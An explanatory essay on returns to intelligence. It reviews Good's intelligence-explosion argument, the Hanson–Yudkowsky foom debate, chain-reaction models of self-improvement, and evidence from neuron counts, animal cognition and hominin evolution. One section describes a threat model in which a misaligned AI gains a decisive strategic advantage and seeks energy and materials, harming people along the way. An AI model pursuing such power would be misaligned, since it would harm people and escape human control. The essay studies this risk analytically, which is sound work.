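# Evolution, brains and corporations as evidence about returns to intelligence

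## What does it mean to ask about returns to intelligence?

Returns to intelligence are how much more a mind, or a group of minds, can achieve when its cognitive ability rises by a given amount. Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on how large these returns are. If a machine somewhat cleverer than the best human scientists could do only somewhat more than they can, the world would have time to adjust, but if it could do enormously more, the machine or whoever controlled it might outmatch everyone else. Because nobody has yet observed a mind far above the human level in all areas, forecasters have argued from the brains of primates, the evolution of humans, gifted individuals, large firms and past inventions.

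Intelligence, in this debate, means ability across many mental tasks. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. An average over many tasks is a crude measure of this ability. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that any single score for the chess computer Deep Blue or for Google Maps would hide what each does well and what it cannot do at all. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. There is no obvious reason to expect a single number to be as informative for machines.

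*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" inconsistently in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide public. According to the critique, he sometimes means the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and sometimes a quantity that could be measured on a single scale. An argument that is sound for one meaning may fail for the other.

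### Resources, ability and power

People also use "returns to intelligence" for several relations that have little to do with one another.

One question is how much smarter a mind becomes with a larger brain, more computing power or more work on its design. In computer chess, Yudkowsky reports that multiplying a fixed program's computing power by a given factor adds a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Better programming helped far more than added computing power. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power.

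Another relation is between ability and further ability, or cognitive reinvestment, as when AI systems design better AI systems. A third is between ability and power over the world, which includes anything a mind can use its intelligence to achieve, such as inventions, profits, persuasion and victories. Strictly, only reinvestment and power are returns to intelligence. The relation between resources and ability is more like a measure of what it takes to produce intelligence. But someone who says that intelligence has diminishing returns could mean any of these relations.

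An invented example shows how widely these returns can differ. Suppose a laboratory has an AI system that scores 100 on a broad range of mental tasks, and doubling its computers raises the score only to 101. The system then works on its own program, finds an improvement worth a tenth of a point, and after that finds almost nothing. But at 101 it also finds a cheap battery design that no system at 100 could have found, and the laboratory takes over the world market. The laboratory has gained a great deal of power despite low returns to both extra computers and self-improvement. Now suppose a rival's system improves itself easily and climbs from 100 to 150 in a month. Its returns to self-improvement are high, but its owner gains little power by using it to find drugs, because every drug must go through years of clinical trials and patients get their medicines hardly any sooner than before.

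*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separately models how algorithms and computing power produce AI capability, how capability speeds up the search for better algorithms, and how capability affects the wider economy. It allows for a narrow acceleration, in which AI systems become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at other valuable work.

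### From Good's argument to a number

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument about reinvestment in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

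Good argues that each machine could improve on the last, but he doesn't establish by how much, and the gains might shrink each time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It may not if ideas become harder to find, or if progress has to wait for some scarce input such as computing power for experiments. Yudkowsky objects instead that Good assumed more than he needed, because a machine could start the process by being very good at computer science even if it were poor at, say, charming people.

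Late in 2008 Yudkowsky debated the matter on a blog with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in a machine's ability). Both men agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

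Yudkowsky's 2013 paper grew out of that exchange. It turns Good's claim into a question about quantity, using the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. In an AI project, k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible.

At k = 0.5, one unit of improvement leads to half a unit more, which leads to a quarter, and so on, so the total approaches 2. For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), or 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 1.1, each round is a tenth larger than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

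| Rounds, counting the first unit as round 1 | Total at k = 0.5 | Total at k = 0.9 | Total at k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1,164 |
| Without end | 2 | 10 | unlimited |

After five rounds, a process that will die out at 10 looks much like one that will never stop. This makes it hard for anyone watching AI systems improve AI systems today to tell which kind they are seeing. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations need not lead to sustained acceleration.

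### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. In one, the fizzle, k is below 1. The argument for this outcome is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more work for each step in performance. If an AI system's improvement is the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in, then a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement, and putting those 6 back in raises the total to only about 6.000003. Millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would then achieve only a little more than one copy, and life would go on mostly as before.

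In the combustion scenario, k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and it already contains many intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover. On this view, AI systems join the economy, take over more and more of its mental work, and gradually raise its growth rate. The result could still be drastic, as Hanson estimated that the world economy would double in between a month and a year.

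An intelligence explosion requires a k well above 1 and quick rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky takes the possibility seriously because humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI system could make the corresponding improvements to itself.

The speed of a chain reaction depends on the time between generations as well as on k. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006. Its neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, k was 0.9946. A pile that reached 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone would have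 doubled its output every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory would come more slowly than one that a system can make by rewriting its own software.

Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the improvements become. He also observes that many recent models track how efficiently AI systems use computing power. Rising efficiency gives the world more AI workers, and he calls this increase an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. More workers are a larger resource, but it remains an open question how much cleverer they could make the next system.

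Authors set the bar for an "explosion" at different heights. A constant k of 1.1, with rounds of equal length, produces ordinary exponential growth once the process is well under way. Cunningham and colleagues ask for more: in their self-sustaining acceleration, the percentage rate of growth itself rises, with no increase in human labour or computing power from outside. By their rough calculation, this would happen if one more point on an index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The figure since the launch of coding agents has been around 9%, and it has been rising. Falling short of their threshold does not mean that improvement stops, as it eventually does with k below 1, only that its percentage rate declines unless outside inputs grow. (Economists who study past technologies estimate a related quantity, the research returns parameter r, which is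 the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.)

### Who gets the gains

A high k does not determine whether growth is local or distributed. In local growth, one project improves so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind. In distributed growth, improvements spread and the whole economy speeds up. Yudkowsky's example of local growth is early humans, who drew further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. His example of distributed growth is China, which was growing at about 8% a year when he wrote, against 3% for Australia, because it could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. He leans towards local growth in the case of AI, because very large returns could turn a seven-day lead into a gap that no rival could close. Hanson expects innovations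 to spread too easily for one project to get that far ahead. Distributed growth could still be bad for humans, because a better mental algorithm passes easily from one machine to another but hardly at all into a human brain.

Local growth matters most when it produces a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to control the world against all opposition. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because whoever dominates it may also have to withstand every present and future attack.

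Whether such a lead would be a disaster depends on the goals of whoever holds it. Yudkowsky argues that a very capable AI system could have almost any goal, and that most goals give their holder a reason to acquire energy, materials and greater ability. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could therefore harm people even if harming them was not one of its goals. Yudkowsky deliberately keeps this argument about motives separate from the question of k. High returns to intelligence would make the choice of goals matter more, whether the outcome was good or bad.

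### Past cases or underlying causes

A disagreement about evidence lay behind the disagreement about AI. Hanson reasons from a reference class, a set of past cases taken as a guide to a new one. His class consists of the rare occasions when growth jumped to a much faster rate: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he says the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast as the population before it. He inferred from the spacing of the jumps that another might be overdue, and from their size that the economy would double every week to month afterwards.

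Psychological experiments lend this way of forecasting some support. People estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine the trips ahead, and imagining the trips in more detail makes them more optimistic and less accurate. Hanson also warns that new concepts are easy to invent, so a forecaster should first try them where data are plentiful. He and Yudkowsky return to this point repeatedly. Hanson defends ideas from the study of economic growth that thousands of researchers have tested over decades, and objects that Yudkowsky's ideas are largely his own.

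Yudkowsky replies that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. He cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the American central bank tried to exploit it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, likewise comes from a period in which human engineers thought at a constant speed. If a doubling takes 18 months and the engineers themselves run on the computers they improve, the next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the infinite series ends within 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe the 36-month figure, but he thinks that anyone who extends the old trend past the arrival of much faster engineers will underestimate how fast computing improves.

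He also complains that everyone picks a different class. Hanson chose economic transitions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true.

Yudkowsky seems to be right about the choice of reference class. Hanson's four events have little in common except that growth sped up, and placing machine intelligence among them already assumes a view about what causes growth. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. But Yudkowsky concedes that his own method supports only loose predictions, such as "things should speed up here", and that complicated models are hard to fit to sparse data. A causal model also needs numbers, and most of them have to come from past cases. The recent economic models partly combine the two approaches, since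 they describe causes, as Yudkowsky wanted, in the well-tested terms of growth economics that Hanson preferred.

A past case is therefore most useful for the relation it lets us observe. Comparisons between brains bear on resources and ability, because they show what animals gain from more neurons and what those neurons require. Human evolution bears on the same relation over time, but provides little evidence about reinvestment, since no early human could redesign a brain. Differences between individuals bear on ability and power, because they show how much more a cleverer person earns, discovers or wins. Firms show how much ability comes from adding more minds of the same kind, and how much power the combination brings. Past inventions bear on reinvestment, through the effort each further advance took, and on power, through what happened to the people who had the invention first.

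## Do bigger brains make cleverer animals?

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and an ox's weighs about as much as a gorilla's, so brain mass alone cannot explain which animals are clever. Biologists long tried to correct for body size, on the theory that a large body needs a large brain to run it. Their usual measure, the encephalization quotient (EQ), divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans have the highest EQ of any mammal, around 6 or 7. But *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives capuchin monkeys an EQ of 2.4 to 4.8 and gorillas and chimpanzees only 1.5 to 3, although researchers often rate the apes as more able. An animal's EQ also depends on which species researchers use to calculate the expected brain mass.

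The number of neurons, the cells that carry and process signals in the brain, may be a better measure than brain mass of the resource that matters for intelligence. Two brains of the same mass can contain very different numbers of neurons.

### Counting neurons

Neurons are hard to count because they sit much closer together in some parts of the brain than in others. Older estimates often came from stereology, in which researchers count cells in small samples of intact tissue and scale up. The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Lent developed another method, the isotropic fractionator, which avoids the problem of uneven density by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid.

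Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) describe how they counted the cells in a whale's brain in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut half of the brain into blocks, 148 of them from the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is heavily involved in complex behaviour. They ground up each block in detergent, which breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole, and stained the nuclei with a fluorescent dye. They then shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly and counted the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope. Each cell has one nucleus, so the average count per millilitre, multiplied by the volume of liquid, gives the number of cells in the block. Finally, they used an antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons to find what fraction of the cells were neurons.

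Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators have applied the method to more than 200 species of vertebrates. The table gives some of their results.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 13 million |
| Rat | 1.8 g | 200 million | 31 million |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Baboon | 149 g | 10.9 billion | 2.9 billion |
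| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

A human brain has about ten times the mass of a baboon's and about eight times the neurons. Rodents gain far fewer neurons from the same proportional increase in brain mass. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that neurons per gram scale as brain mass to the power −0.367 among rodents and −0.123 among primates. The total number of neurons therefore grows as brain mass to the power 0.633 in rodents and 0.877 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons is thus 38 times as heavy, compared with 14 times for a primate brain.

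The difference comes from the size of the neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compare brain tissue to a bowl of peaches. Counting the nuclei in a gram of brain gives an estimate of the average size of a neuron with all its branches, just as counting the stones in the bowl gives the average size of a peach. In most mammals, neurons become larger as the cortex gains more of them, but in primates they hardly grow. Across 41 species, the mass of the cortex grew as the number of its neurons to the power 1.087 in primates and 1.688 in all the others. A larger set of species has since brought the second exponent down to 1.576, still well above the primate figure.

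A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh around twenty times as much as a real human brain. The human brain has 430 times as many neurons as a rat's, and rodent brain mass grows with the number of neurons raised to the power 1.58. The enlarged brain would therefore weigh about 14,500 times as much as the rat's 1.8-gram brain, or 26 kg. Starting from the mouse gives 31 kg.

That result depends on the choice of rodents. The rule that Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues fitted to non-primate mammals in general has an exponent of 1.291 for the whole brain, which would bring the weight down to about 7 kg. But the primate pattern still has a very large advantage in the cortex, where their rule implies that a non-primate would need roughly 20 kg of tissue to hold 16 billion neurons, compared with 1.2 kg in humans. The two results probably differ because the largest mammals have most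 of their neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where neurons are small and densely packed.

The elephant shows why neurons in the whole brain and neurons in the cortex should be counted separately. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that an elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. They suggest that the elephant needs these neurons to control its trunk or to process very low-pitched calls. Its cortex is twice as heavy as a human's but has a third as many neurons. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans. In the whole brain, humans have about three times as many neurons as these apes, according to Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013), in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

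Whales are the most serious challenge to the idea that humans have the most cortical neurons. Earlier stereological studies estimated about 13 billion in the minke whale and over 37 billion in the pilot whale, which is more than twice the human number. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues found only 3.2 billion in the minke whale and think the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue. Their count comes from half the brain of one animal, and it supports a theory their laboratory has defended for years. Still, their method and stereology have given similar results elsewhere, and 3.2 billion is close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for other non-primates predicts. The new figure is probably nearer the truth, though nobody has yet used their method on a pilot whale.

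### Tests of ability across species

Counting neurons shows how much of a resource each animal has. To learn what the resource does, researchers have to test the animals.

Robert Deaner, a psychologist at Grand Valley State University, and his colleagues compared non-human primates across a broad range of mental tasks and found that some species did consistently better than others. In 2007 they tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted this general ability. The university's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, the main part of the cortex in mammals, were good predictors, but measures that corrected for body size were not. Neocortex size predicted ability no better than whole-brain size, though researchers had often assumed it would because they regarded the neocortex as the thinking part.

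Deaner warned against taking this result too literally. Men have larger brains than women on average, but their IQ scores don't consistently differ, which suggests that a larger body does take up some brain capacity. He also found it hard to imagine that elephants and whales are smarter than people. He thought the right correction for body size is probably small, but not zero.

Later work on primates has mostly agreed with him. In its summary of the field, *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) names absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio, which compares the neocortex with the rest of the brain, as the best predictors of ability. But absolute brain size is hard to separate from body size. According to *Whatever you want*, a study of why research on primate brains so often gives inconsistent results, body size accounts for more than 90% of the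 variation in brain size between primates. Primates with large brains nearly always have large bodies too, and they usually live long lives. Carel van Schaik, one of Deaner's co-authors, suggests that long-lived animals gain more from being flexible because they have longer to benefit from it. If so, long lives may help explain why the larger species evolved to be cleverer.

The largest experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014), went beyond primates and tested 567 animals from 36 species, mostly mammals but including a few birds, on two tasks. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in one place. The experimenter then moved the food while the animal watched, and the animal failed if it still searched the old place. In the second, the animal learned to reach round to the open end of an opaque cylinder to get food. The experimenter then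 switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep reaching round to the end instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and it explained considerably more of the variation between species than brain volume corrected for body mass.

This result may not extend far beyond monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025), a re-analysis of the first task, found that only monkeys and apes did better than the one-in-three success rate expected from guessing among three places. MacLean's team had already reported that brain size was correlated with performance among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). The other groups contained few species, and the re-analysis included only three kinds of bird, so a weak relation could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, a relation that is clear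 in only one group of related animals is poor evidence for a law covering all brains.

Brain size does not easily explain the abilities of crows. Mahon gives the brains of the crow family a mass of 6 to 15 grams, while those of the great apes reach 500 grams or more. Yet *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds perform about as well as great apes at holding back an unhelpful movement. Neuron counts may explain the birds' performance better than brain mass does, since Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues point to evidence that the number of cortical neurons is correlated with ability among birds as well as primates. It is also unclear what the tasks measure. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that MacLean's results offer no insight into how self-control evolved. In the stricter sense, self-control means giving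 up a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots do well on tests of that kind, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the cylinder task is a bad test for them.

Even a perfect correlation between brain size and performance would not show how much cleverer bigger-brained animals are, which is what forecasters want to know. Scores on a task like the cylinder cannot go above 100%, so they cannot measure how much cleverer one successful species is than another. Ranking species by ability shows that primates with larger brains tend to perform better, but a ranking does not measure the size of the difference. Correlation also does not establish what causes what, and *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* notes that virtually all the evidence in this field is correlational.

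### Brain size and test scores in people

The effect of brain size ought to be easier to see among people, because their wiring differs far less from one another's than from that of apes, and they can all take the same tests. In 2013, Yudkowsky gave the correlation between brain size and IQ as about 0.3. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of Differing Methods, Disputed Estimates and Discordant Interpretations*, pooled 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and concluded that the most reasonable estimates are slightly lower, in the mid-0.20s.

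At a correlation of 0.25, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in test scores. Someone with a larger brain than 84% of the population would be expected to score less than 4 IQ points above average. Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Are Smarter, But Not By Much* describes a study based on the UK Biobank, a British health database that then held brain scans of roughly 20,000 people. The study's sample was 70% larger than those of all earlier studies combined, and it also found a real but small effect. Participants took only a short test of logic and reasoning, and short tests have a good deal of random error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are.

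Brain size may not cause all of even this small effect. Yudkowsky notes that good nutrition or freedom from parasites in childhood could produce both a larger brain and a better score. He also points out that John von Neumann, a mathematician whom many of his colleagues considered the cleverest person alive, did not need a brain twice the normal size. Something other than size must account for most of the difference between him and an average person.

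Human brains vary too little in size to show what a large increase would do. Mahon gives a normal range of 1,100 to 1,800 grams. Yudkowsky concludes from this variation that a brain 25% larger than average does not automatically make its owner superintelligent, but nobody has tested a person with a brain four times the usual size.

### What extra neurons cost

Even if more neurons help, most animals have few of them, partly because each extra neuron needs more food. Herculano-Houzel compared three rodents and three primates, including humans, using others' measurements of how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, their brains use. The largest brain had more than 1,200 times as many neurons as the smallest, but glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% and showed no trend with brain size or neuron size. A billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 86 billion in a human brain need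 about 516.

This explains a fact that once seemed to set humans apart. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses around 20% of its energy, simply because it has so many neurons. The same finding also means that doubling the number of neurons doubles the energy a brain uses. Any diminishing returns to larger brains must therefore come from what the added neurons do, or from drawbacks other than energy use. Neurons in the cortex use more energy than average, at about 15.5 kilocalories per billion, because each uses nearly twenty times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. The six species are a small sample, and none of them has a brain larger than a human's.

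A modern person would need about one extra meal's worth of energy to run a second human brain's worth of neurons. An ape that lives on raw plants has much less energy to spare, and Judaš and colleagues cite calculations that the largest great apes cannot get enough to support both their big bodies and more neurons. On this account, our ancestors escaped the limit by eating meat and later by cooking, since cooked food takes less time to chew and yields more energy. The same limit may affect predators. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells* reports that a brown bear's cortex is about ten times as large as a cat's but has about the same number of neurons, some 250 million. Herculano-Houzel suspects that a big predator cannot catch enough food to support more neurons.

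Growing a large brain is even more demanding. Estimates of the share of a newborn's resting energy used by its brain range from about half, in Mahon's review, to 87%, in a review by Judaš and colleagues. The mother supplies this energy, first in pregnancy and then in milk, and some biologists think the amount she can supply sets the limit on brain size in apes and humans. A baby's head must also fit through its mother's pelvis, whose shape is a compromise between childbirth and walking upright. At birth, human brains are only about 28% of their adult size, compared with roughly 40% in chimpanzees.

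These limits apply to animals that eat, give birth and walk. They could have stopped evolution from enlarging a brain even if a larger one would have been much cleverer, so the present size of the human brain does not show that further growth would have been useless. Computers do not face these limits, though they face others, such as the supply of chips and electricity.

### More neurons or better organisation?

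The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, called it "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". In an interview for BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, she described humans as "just that generic primate with a 1.2kg brain".

Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, and they have mathematics, writing and spacecraft. Someone forecasting AI might conclude that, if the rest of the brain's design is the same, doubling the number of neurons produced an enormous increase in ability, and that a further doubling might produce another.

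Yudkowsky rejects the first step. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he says most of the differences between the two species are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that they lie in how the brain processes information. He argues that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly under strong pressure. If our early ancestor *Australopithecus* had needed only a brain four times larger to become human, the change should have taken far less than the millions of years it did take. Brains grew fourfold and not a hundredfold, which he does think is evidence against the fizzle scenario's exponentially rising requirements, at least for hardware. But because size and algorithms changed together, nobody can tell from the record what effect size alone would have had.

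Yudkowsky's timing argument is suggestive but not decisive. The brain's need for food and the dangers of childbirth could also have slowed its growth, so the long time it took *Homo sapiens* to evolve need not mean that evolution was improving the algorithms. His claim that the two changes cannot be separated is stronger. A count of neurons doesn't show how they connect, just as a count of the transistors in two computers doesn't show which programs they run. Herculano-Houzel's cell counts and Yudkowsky's claim about algorithms could both be entirely right.

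Anatomists looking for signs of reorganisation disagree about what they have found. Old figures by the anatomist Brodmann, reproduced in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, put the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, at nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's. Mahon reports that more recent studies find the human frontal cortex about as large as expected for a great ape with a human-sized brain. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, also find nothing exceptional in the overall size of the human neocortex. They point instead to the outer parts of the cerebellum and their links with the cortex, which expanded markedly in great apes and humans.

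Two extinct species in our own genus had much smaller brains than modern humans, whose brains average about 1,350 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals and had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. The rule for primates would give *naledi* between 31 and 39 billion neurons and *floresiensis* about 29 billion, roughly as many as an orangutan. Yet *floresiensis* made sophisticated stone tools and may have crossed the sea by boat.

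If the number of neurons were nearly all that mattered, a creature with as many as an orangutan should have behaved much like one. The tools are therefore evidence for Yudkowsky's side, but not proof, because the neuron counts are extrapolated from skull volume, and because toolmakers can learn from one another, so a technique may outlast the larger-brained ancestors who invented it. The tools also fall far short of the full range of what modern humans do. The case of *naledi* is weaker, since there is less agreement about what it could do.

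The small-brained species and the apes together suggest that the same number of neurons can support quite different abilities. That undermines predictions of when machines will match people that are based on plotting the growth of computing power against the size of the brain. Yudkowsky calls them "entirely pointless", because every improvement in algorithms changes how much the same hardware can do.

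## Did evolution meet diminishing returns on the way to humans?

Living species differ in both brain size and brain organisation, so comparing them cannot show how hard each improvement was to reach. Fossils can be dated, so they offer evidence about the pace of change. If each advance in intelligence had taken natural selection longer than the one before, progress should have slowed as our ancestors approached the modern human form. Yudkowsky sees no sign of a slowdown, and this is one of his main reasons for expecting high returns to intelligence in machines.

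He starts with three points in the history of the hominins, the group that includes humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. He argues that if returns had diminished sharply, the second stretch should have taken perhaps ten times as long as the first. He then raises the objection that the dates mean little unless we also know how much more intelligent each species was than the last. He answers that throats shaped for speech, stone tools, campfires and brain sizes seem to have improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. This is only an impression, because nobody has a scale for measuring the intelligence of *Homo erectus*. His other argument, which is based on the resources brains use, doesn't need such a scale.

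### What a growing brain implies

An animal can spend its energy on its brain, its immune system or any other organ. Yudkowsky compares these uses by their marginal fitness returns, meaning the extra reproductive success an organism gains from one more unit of energy spent on an organ or ability. If a little more energy would bring more surviving offspring when spent on the immune system than on the brain, animals that shifted energy to the immune system would leave more descendants. The shift would continue until the two returns were about equal.

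Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If the animal can already outwit the deer it hunts, better thinking adds little, so natural selection will favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other organs. If better thinking still brings large benefits, each unit of energy the brain uses now brings more benefit than before, and selection will favour a brain larger than the original. Hominin brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though larger brains needed more food. Yudkowsky concludes that extra brain tissue must have kept improving thought, and that better thinking must have kept benefiting hominins.

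Cheaper lighting can have the same effect. When efficient bulbs arrive, a household that already lights its rooms as brightly as it likes will spend less, but one that used to sit in the dark to save money may spend more. If it used to buy ten hours of light a week at £1 an hour and now buys thirty at 50p, its bill rises from £10 to £15. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. On Yudkowsky's account, better mental algorithms reduced the energy needed for a given amount of thinking, and our ancestors ended up using more energy on thinking overall.

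An improvement need not have this effect if something else holds the brain back. In another of his examples, each meal needs a bun, which takes one unit of work, and a hot dog. The first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and so on, so nine meals take 9 units for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. If a machine makes the buns, the cook saves 9 units, but the tenth hot dog takes 10, so the cook still cannot make a tenth meal. Similarly, improving one part of the brain would achieve little if thought also depended on another part that was becoming ever harder to enlarge. Since hominin brains did grow, no bottleneck of this kind can have stopped them for good.

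The argument establishes less than it may seem to, because its first step, in which selection settles on a balance between organs, works only if returns diminish. If each extra unit of energy spent on the brain brought more benefit than the last, the brain would keep growing until the other organs starved.

Brains can grow even if the returns to a larger brain are diminishing at every moment, provided the whole curve of benefits moves upwards. If using E units of energy on the brain brings a benefit of a × ln(E), which flattens as E rises, and each unit takes away p units of benefit elsewhere, then the best amount to use is E = a/p. A fourfold increase in E then means that a/p rose fourfold, as it would if better algorithms quadrupled the value of thinking. Yudkowsky himself says that the growth of the brain reveals very little about the shape of the curve.

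### How much must a mutation help?

Population genetics gives him a firmer limit on how far returns could have fallen. A mutation has an advantage of s if its carriers leave, on average, 1 + s times as many offspring as other members of the population. It starts in a single individual, so it usually disappears by chance, for instance because the carrier dies young. The probability that it eventually spreads to everyone is about 2s. If it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size.

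For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, ln(N) is 13.12, so the mutation takes 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations, to spread through the population. That is roughly 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Even with so large an advantage, 94 out of 100 such mutations die out. Population size has little effect on the time, which falls only to 614 generations with 10,000 individuals. A smaller advantage both lowers a mutation's chance of spreading and slows its spread.

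| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |
| 0.003% | 0.006% | 875,000 | 22 million |

Hominins have existed for only about seven million years, so selection could not have spread a mutation with an advantage of 0.003% in the time available. Each mutation that did spread must therefore have had at least some minimum benefit. If the benefits of new mutations had fallen below that minimum, the brain would have stopped improving.

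Yudkowsky considers the objection that selection for intelligence may have become so intense that progress continued even though each improvement was worth much less than before. He mentions claims from molecular biology that human genetic change sped up as much as a hundredfold after farming began. He replies that even then, each mutation had to bring enough benefit to spread. And if so much selection did go into human brains, he adds, we should expect humans to be vastly cleverer than chimpanzees.

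Many mutations can spread at the same time, but a mutation that helps only once another is already common has to spread after it. Five million years is about 200,000 generations, enough for only about 230 mutations to spread one after another if each takes 875 generations. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains and contain hardly any new organs.

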